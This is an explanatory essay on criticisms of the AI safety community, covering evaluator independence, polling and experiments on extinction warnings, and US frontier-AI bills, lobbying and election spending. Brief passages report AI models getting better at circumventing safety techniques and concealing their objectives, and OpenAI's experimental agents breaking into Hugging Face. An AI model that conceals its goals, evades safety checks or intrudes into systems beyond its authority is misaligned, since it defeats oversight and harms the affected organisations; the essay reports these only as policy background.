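Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined METR, would rather make trust less necessary. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of evaluators "verifying" or "auditing" a company's safety, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape control. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that many people can argue about what it means. It would then matter much less who paid METR or who its staff socialised with.

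Some of the companies' reasons for refusing are good, because certain details could help an attacker or a less careful competitor. An evaluator that companies invite in can't overrule them. A government inspector with legal powers could, and a company couldn't end the arrangement over an unwelcome report. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

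## Do warnings of extinction hide present harms or help sell AI?

Warnings of extinction could serve AI companies through their effect on the public, even if every evaluator were independent. AI ethics researchers say the warnings distract people from the harm AI does now and advertise AI by making it sound powerful. The first claim requires evidence that attention to extinction takes attention away from something else, and the second requires evidence that customers or investors respond well to being frightened.

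### What readers worry about after extinction headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for distraction in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick the best-looking result afterwards.

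Some groups of participants read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits. Others read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so they sounded alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how much they would matter if they happened.

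The table compares people who read extinction headlines with people who read nothing. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
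| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. The average rose by 0.28 points, as it would if 28 in every 100 readers moved up one point. Worry about present harms mostly stayed level or rose slightly.

The May result for impact is the exception. It only just missed significance and is the best evidence in the study for distraction, but the June experiment did not reproduce it. A simple average of the two results is a very small fall, about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. In June, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, and more likely to cause them, than existential ones.

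The experiments measured the short-term effects of five headlines. The control group read nothing but had also lived through 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was in the news for months, so the experiments measured only the effect of hearing a little more about it.

A bigger limitation is that participants can rate every danger ten out of ten, while editors and foundations have to choose between dangers because front pages and budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

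### What Americans feared in 2026

The share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

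When pollsters make people choose between fears about AI, though, extinction usually ranks below other harms. Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own, and 52 per cent chose humans while 33 per cent chose the agents. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported an August survey in which the main fear was that AI would replace workers. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than climate change or running short of money.

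These answers are compatible. Many people will say they are concerned about extinction if a pollster brings it up, and still worry more about their jobs.

Quinnipiac's polls also provide a rough check on whether talk of extinction distracts people from everyday harms. In September 2026, 53 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Between the two polls, Jacob Coxon published his widely read resignation post and the AI companies called for a slowdown. If talk of extinction had distracted people, the share should have fallen. Much else happened in those six months, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the experiments.

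### Two groups of researchers who seldom work together

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* looks at researchers instead of the public. It covers 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, found by keyword search and then checked by a language model. From these it builds a network of the 4,564 researchers with more than one paper, linking any two who have written a paper together.

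In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. If the labels "safety" and "ethics" had been assigned at random, the figure would have been 21.5 per cent.

The two fields are separate, but the paper describes the gap more dramatically than some of its numbers justify. It stresses that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of researchers lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between them. When the safety and ethics labels are randomly shuffled, the figure is still 52.9 per cent. Most of this dependence therefore comes from the way academics collaborate, and would exist without any quarrel between safety and ethics. About half of the 4,564 researchers had also published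 work that matched keywords from both fields, although a single matching paper was enough to be counted.

The fact that safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together does not show that one field is crowding out the other. The study found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both, so the two fields were similar in size. *Whose Safety?*, which counted papers in a similar way, found that both had grown a great deal since 2020. They could still be competing for the same grants or new students, which coauthorship data would not show.

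### Funders, editors and lawmakers

A proper test of whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms would measure whether present harms received a smaller share of a limited resource, such as one foundation's AI grants or one newspaper's AI coverage, as extinction received more. Counting the laws passed on each subject would also help, if the count accounted for laws already in preparation before extinction became news.

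The evidence about lawmakers is mostly anecdotal and mixed. *Mind the Gap!* complains that the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit in Britain, largely neglects bias and fairness. But the report has sections on bias, privacy and jobs. At least some legislators have accepted the distraction argument. Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

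The best evidence that warnings of extinction distract from present harms is still that most AI companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. The warnings probably don't make ordinary people forget present harms, but they could plausibly shift the priorities of institutions. The evidence so far neither establishes nor rules out such a shift.

### Whether danger could sell a product

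AI companies have warned of disaster and grown enormously, which critics can cite as evidence that the warnings are advertising. But Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, suggest a simpler explanation for the link between hype and fear: ChatGPT impressed people, so investors put money into AI, and the rapid progress that followed made more people worry about extinction.

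Warnings of extinction may lose an AI company few sales, even if they don't win it any, because the danger, if it is real, falls on everyone, whether or not they are customers. A driver who hears that a car's brakes fail can stay safe by buying another car, but a company that uses Claude to process invoices would be no safer from extinction if it cancelled its subscription. This weakens the usual reply to the critics, which is that no sensible company frightens its customers.

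Warnings could also help sell a product. In a 2013 paper in *Psychological Science*, the marketing and psychology researchers Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope found that a warning about side effects could make a product more attractive to people who judged it after a delay. They argued that people's sense of the danger fades with time, while their impression of an honest seller remains. The products studied included cigarettes, and the danger was to the buyer, so the result may not carry over to AI. If it does, warnings would help sell AI more by making the company seem honest than by making the machine seem powerful, which is closer to the "safety branding" that *The MisAnthropic Statement* complained about.

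The best-known anecdote is from February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. Newspapers around the world then wrote about research that would otherwise have interested mainly specialists. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, but the timing alone does not show that the scare contributed. The State of AI, a news site, asserts that "Doom talk has been good for Anthropic". Many critics would agree, but this is an opinion about cause and effect rather than a measurement.

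### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2026 Anthropic told potential shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

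Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the risk warnings in Anthropic's filing the wildest in the history of IPOs. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and nobody thinks it was using fear to sell shares. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

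US law is enough to explain why the prospectus includes the warning. A company selling shares must disclose the important risks it knows about, and shareholders can sue if it leaves one out. Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, so a prospectus that omitted this risk would have been hard to defend legally.

The document's tone is more informative than the presence of the warning, because the law leaves the company some choice about emphasis. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tried to sound like a normal company. He thinks it played down the danger "quite a lot", though he worries about extinction himself and would have liked a blunter document. If Anthropic's executives believed that fear raised the share price, they would probably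 have written more about existential risk here.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The company's growing revenue gave investors an ordinary reason to buy. Mowshowitz puts it at $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45 per cent in three months. Five days after the listing, the shares closed below the offer price, though the warnings had not changed. The listing shows that investors will tolerate talk of extinction, but it doesn't show that such talk makes them willing to pay more.

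### The market after the call to slow down

Amodei made his call for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September 2026. When markets opened on Monday, many AI shares fell. The chipmaker Nvidia closed down 3.3 per cent (The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026)). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 per cent in Tokyo, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

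*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that shares in some large technology companies rose that morning, with Alphabet up almost 2 per cent, Microsoft 1.6 per cent and Meta roughly 1.4 per cent. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that if progress slowed, such companies could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had. On that reading, investors were working out which companies would spend less money and gave little thought to human extinction.

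This is weak evidence about advertising. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares, so there was no direct measure of how the call affected their value. Among their big shareholders, SoftBank fell sharply and Amazon slipped about 1.6 per cent, while Alphabet rose. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel and investors expected interest rates to rise, which could also have moved share prices. Amodei had also asked for a slowdown, which threatens sales in a way that a warning alone does not. Still, if investors heard such statements mainly as proof of how powerful AI had become, the chipmakers' shares should have risen.

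The public was also wary of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 86 per cent wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Businesses buy most AI services, but voters elect the people who could restrict those services.

The claim that warnings of extinction sell AI rests on anecdotes so far, and the market evidence gives it little support. A fairly cheap experiment could test it. A researcher could show a company's warnings to some managers who choose software but not to others, then ask both groups which supplier they would pick and how much they would pay. Hoes and Gilardi also asked their participants about AI's benefits, and their data are public, so anyone could check whether those who had just read about extinction thought AI would be more useful.

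## Do the laws these communities support favour the largest AI companies?

AI safety groups, some with effective altruist funding, have spent several years asking legislators to regulate the most capable AI models. David Sacks and Marc Andreessen allege that such rules protect the leading companies. If they are right, the rules should burden newcomers most, and the leading companies should welcome them. Both predictions are easier to check than anyone's motives, because the bills and much of the lobbying over them are public.

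Most of the bills cover developers based on their size and the number of operations they used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. On chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. Newer chips would reduce that cost, but few start-ups could afford it.

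| Bill | Outcome | Developers with the full set of duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Those who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million |
| SB 53, California | Signed, September 2025 | Those above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed, December 2025 | Much the same as SB 53 |
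| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Introduced, July 2026 | The largest developers, with lighter tiers below them |
| SB 27, California | Introduced, December 2026 | Those spending over $1 billion a year on frontier research, with a model above 10^25 operations |

### SB 1047 and the companies that fought it

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth-led group now called Encode, and the economic policy group Economic Security California Action. The bill would have required a developer above its threshold to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

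Developers of open models were seriously worried that early drafts of the bill could make them responsible for what other people did with their models. Wiener amended it so that anyone who spent more than $10 million altering a covered model became responsible for the new version, and so that the shutdown requirement did not apply to copies outside the developer's control.

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all publicly criticised the bill, while Elon Musk supported it (Jackson 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*). Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Eight members of Congress from California also intervened, which Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls an unusual step over a state bill.

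Anthropic, the company closest to the safety movement, was somewhere in between. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to change the movement's first big bill by removing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred and dropping a planned new regulator. He made many of the changes, which weakened the bill. Dario Amodei then gave it lukewarm support, writing to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

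The bill's supporters had financial interests too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses and might have gained customers from compulsory audits. He gave up his shares after opponents pointed this out.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. If that was his real reason, the bill failed because it put too few requirements on small developers.

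### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the bill's sponsors as Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety laws.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, SB 53. Legislators dropped a requirement that the biggest companies have independent audits starting in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold for the full set of duties, so medium-sized companies avoided some of them. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed European or federal rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. In a reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says Anthropic argued for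 a stronger version and was not what limited the final one.

OpenAI did not treat Encode as an ally. In October 2025 Encode's lawyer, Calvin, said that OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena demanding, among other things, his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI, which was then in court against Musk, said it wanted to know who was behind Encode.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that the fines could endanger smaller companies, although the bill applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing. His complaint is at odds with the accusation that Anthropic uses regulation to crush start-ups.

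Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine to $3 million, but developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Illinois has since passed its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

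SB 53 soon proved narrow. When OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho. For example, the law's definition of a loss of control requires death or injury. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom responded that September with an order reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

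### Who has to do what in California

Three hypothetical developers show how the thresholds apply. The first is a start-up that adapts other companies' models and itself uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. The second trains an open model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $100 million a year. The third is a frontier company above both thresholds.

| Duty under SB 53 | Start-up | Open-model developer | Frontier company |
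|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | No | Yes |
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add assessments of catastrophic risk to that report | No | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | No | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes |
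| Face fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | No | Yes |

Amodei told Sacks in 2025 that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. That slightly overstates the exemption, because the open-model developer in the middle column still has three duties. But none of them requires it to recall a model that others have copied, so it can comply and still release its models openly. Meta's revenue would put it in the last column if it trained such a model, whether or not it published the weights.

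On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) points to a clarification, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that this figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. On these figures, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under California law.

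Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. A reply to that post notes that Kaplan's statement does not rule out that the company's largest models exceeded the threshold, and one such model is enough. Anthropic also publishes a compliance framework, as a covered company would. But the law does not require it to issue a report for a Claude model below the threshold, even if that model is among the best in the world, though Anthropic issues such reports anyway.

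A safety law could treat a less efficient newcomer more strictly than a leading company. Suppose a start-up needs 2 × 10^26 operations to match a Claude model that took 8 × 10^25. The start-up would have to publish a report on its model, but Anthropic would not, even though the models are equally capable. The difference seems accidental, since legislators used computing power as a rough measure of danger. The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023.

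Outside estimates suggest that other leading companies have crossed the threshold. Our World in Data, using figures from Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra highest, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, and the seven models with the largest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models in the data have no estimate, including many of the newest. Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude have usually been too high.

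### What compliance costs

Data on compliance costs are scarce. In 2025 Will Rinehart, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several chatbots to estimate how much work various AI bills would create. For the original RAISE bill, their estimates ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. Chatbots are a weak source for such estimates, but the order of magnitude is believable for a law that mostly requires documents.

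At $300 an hour, 2,800 hours would cost $840,000. That would hurt a start-up earning $20 million, at 4.2 per cent of its revenue, but the state laws exempt such a company. It is 0.17 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, and about 0.001 per cent for Anthropic at the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic earns the equivalent of California's maximum fine for one violation in about eight minutes. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure in that quarter at nearly $10 billion, which is $840,000 every eleven minutes.

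Compulsory audits would cost more. If an audit regime cost each company $15 million a year, about what METR sought for all its work in 2026, it would take 3 per cent of revenue from a company that had just reached $500 million in revenue and about 0.02 per cent from Anthropic. As a share of revenue, the burden would be heaviest for a successful challenger that had just grown large enough for the law to apply. Gradual tiers would help, so for anyone worried about competition, the way an audit bill scales its requirements with company size is the first thing to check.

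### Congress and the state laws

Technology investors and most of the large companies have wanted Congress to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Anthropic and the safety groups had opposed the ban.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, revived the idea in June 2026 with a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, the bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trade unions and consumer advocates objected. One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

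The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, in tiers based on a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a Republican co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, describing it as "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the frontier. The act would also replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

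Supporters of pre-emption say that start-ups can't afford to follow fifty different laws. Each extra law does add a fixed cost, so this is a good argument about AI regulation in general, but it is weak against these three laws because they require little or nothing of small companies. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a weaker national rule, nearly all of the savings would go to the largest developers.

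### The calls to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. On 12 September, Amodei called for the slowdown itself. In November he proposed laws that would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block a dangerous training run, and a company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Sacks called his plan regulatory capture as well.

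Whether a waiting period protects the leader depends on who has to wait. Suppose the leader finishes a new model every six months and its nearest rival is three months behind. If both must wait three months before using a new model to build the next, each generation takes nine months and the rival stays three months behind. If only the company in front has to wait, the rival catches up after one generation. Amodei's version would apply to any company that made a large enough jump, so it looks closer to the first case. It would slow everyone's progress and might leave the ranking unchanged, which a leader could easily accept.

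Compulsory testing could also either help or hurt the largest companies. It delays the strongest models most if regulators save the hardest tests for them, but a company that passes gets something like official approval. The power to block a training run is harder to explain as a favour to Anthropic, which would be among the first companies to face it.

A limit based on results would be harder for an efficient leading company to avoid than the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that pretraining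 loss does not reflect the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still improve its models after pretraining.

Safety groups have since backed a bill aimed at the leading AI companies. California senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the biggest developers spend on frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for such research. They could still sell the model to customers in the meantime. A smaller rival might then be able to use it for research before its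 maker could, if the maker's terms of service allowed that.

Lifland and colleagues work for Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. They have advised one of the bill's sponsors and support the bill because they think it could slow AI development. Its threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending would exempt almost every start-up. Its threshold of 10^25 operations, rather than 10^26, would also make it much more likely to cover efficient companies like Anthropic.

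### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), the bill's main test would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

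Safety advocates objected mostly to the procedure. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act and finds it much weaker:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, and companies could pay them. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.
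- The court would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noted that nothing told it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.
- The draft would override the three state laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

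The third point would matter a great deal in practice. A company earning $16.8 billion a quarter can show a judge fairly precisely what a month's delay would cost, while the government would have to rely on a disputed estimate of the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

Hashim also thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. But he considers it indefensible to freeze the rules when Clark expects that AI may be able to improve itself without human help as soon as 2027.

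Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into a bill, and did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft needn't include everything the company wants, but thinks that starting from such weak terms was a bad sign. He suspects that Anthropic is more afraid of rules being enforced against itself than of a government too weak to enforce them against everyone. The company had reason to be afraid, since the Trump administration had already forced it to suspend two models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic then promised to revise the draft.

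A month later, Amodei published an essay calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous training. The criticism may have changed his mind, or he may find it easier to write an essay than a law that binds his own company. The revised text of the bill will be better evidence than the essay or the apology.

The draft would have protected Anthropic from the government more than from competitors. The loudest objections came from Encode and *Transformer*, which both get money that comes from early Anthropic investors. Their objections are evidence against the charge that these groups exist to get Anthropic the laws it wants.

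### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies and their investors also took opposite sides in the 2026 elections. Most of the spending came from two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic |
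| Early funds | $125 million raised in 2025 | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Position | One national standard in place of state AI laws | Stronger safety and transparency rules |
| Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act | Opposed | Supported |

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. The OpenAI money came from one of its executives and some of its investors, not from the company itself.

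The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis by *The Intercept* summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of it, or 42 per cent, for or against Bores in a Democratic primary for a seat in New York City. He lost to Micah Lasher in June. Bores said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, which is probably true, although he may have had an interest in presenting his loss that way.

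Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races and had $34 million left. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly formed Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties.

The super PACs lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they supported also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. That gives Public First too much credit, because the president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections and voters had many other concerns. Bores's defeat is similarly weak evidence that the super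 PACs' money worked.

The donations are more useful as evidence of what each donor wanted. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman paid to defeat the legislator who wrote a law that applied to OpenAI and exempted nearly every start-up. If Brockman had expected the law to shield OpenAI from competition, he would have had less reason to oppose him. Anthropic's donation in the legislator's support is harder to interpret, since it could reflect belief in the law or an expectation of profiting from it.

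### How well the record fits capture

The bills mostly do the opposite of what capture theory predicts. Their thresholds exempt small developers, and OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, the strictest of them. When lobbyists succeeded, they usually weakened the largest companies' duties, for example by removing compulsory audits or the ban on risky releases. This looks more like what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, and the safety groups were on the losing side.

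Anthropic's record reflects less well on the company than on the movement. It supported SB 53 when most of the industry did not, but the law largely requires companies to publish the kind of safety framework Anthropic already had. Complying therefore takes Anthropic little extra work, while the law requires more of large rivals that had published less, such as xAI. Anthropic was less enthusiastic about giving a government the power to stop it, both in its response to a 2024 bill and in its own draft two years later. A company that wanted honest rules and feared a hostile administration might have done the same.

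Export controls on advanced chips fit the accusation better. They restrict what Chinese companies can buy, and those companies make the cheapest serious competitors to American models. Many people in AI safety support the controls, and Amodei lists Anthropic's support for them among the stands that have hurt the company. Anthropic does lose some goodwill and sales, but the controls also handicap its rivals, which SB 53 does not. The controls also hurt a large American company, the chipmaker Nvidia, which loses sales because of them.

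Compulsory evaluation would also bring work and influence to evaluators, many of whom come from the safety movement. This gives part of the movement an interest in such laws that is separate from the AI companies' interests.

The widest proposal so far came from Newsom's administration. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends state standards for "all AI companies", with independent testing at every stage of development, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. If legislators applied all these measures to small developers, start-ups would face the burden Andreessen has warned about. The recommendations are not a bill, and a sensible bill would scale the duties to a developer's size.

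The thresholds may change. *California SB 53* (2025) already acknowledges that models from smaller companies could become dangerous and require further legislation. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 9 × 10^26 operations in 2026 will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2030. At the chip prices assumed above, that would cost about $15 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Legislators would then have to leave such a model unregulated or extend the law to the start-up that made it.

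## Did these communities speed up the building of advanced AI?

Some of the people now asking governments to slow AI down may have helped to speed it up. They could have done so in good faith, by convincing founders and investors that advanced AI was possible, supplying companies with staff, inventing techniques that made products work, or starting companies that joined the race. The charge is awkward for people in AI safety because most of them think a faster race is more dangerous.

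A list of these communities' contributions can't show how much they sped up the building of advanced AI. If worried researchers make an advance in January that somebody else would have made in July, they have brought it forward by six months, and its effects after July would have happened anyway. The hard part is estimating how long the next group would have taken.

### Founders and investors

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman was teasing a critic, since Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances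 of survival.

Other accounts, such as The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, support much of what Altman said. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) adds that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders, and that Thiel and Altman later discussed DeepMind's progress. OpenAI was partly a reaction to Google, which owns DeepMind, and Anthropic was a reaction to OpenAI, so a delay to DeepMind might also have delayed OpenAI and Anthropic.

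But DeepMind's founders were already looking for money when they met Thiel, and another investor could have supplied it. Finding one in 2010 might have taken a year or more. A few years later it would have been much easier, because neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests. The main technical advances came from outside these communities. In 2017, Google researchers with no particular interest in AI safety invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Nobody can give a precise figure, but Yudkowsky plausibly brought forward the founding of DeepMind by about a year and the arrival of today's AI by less.

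### Careers advice and training programmes

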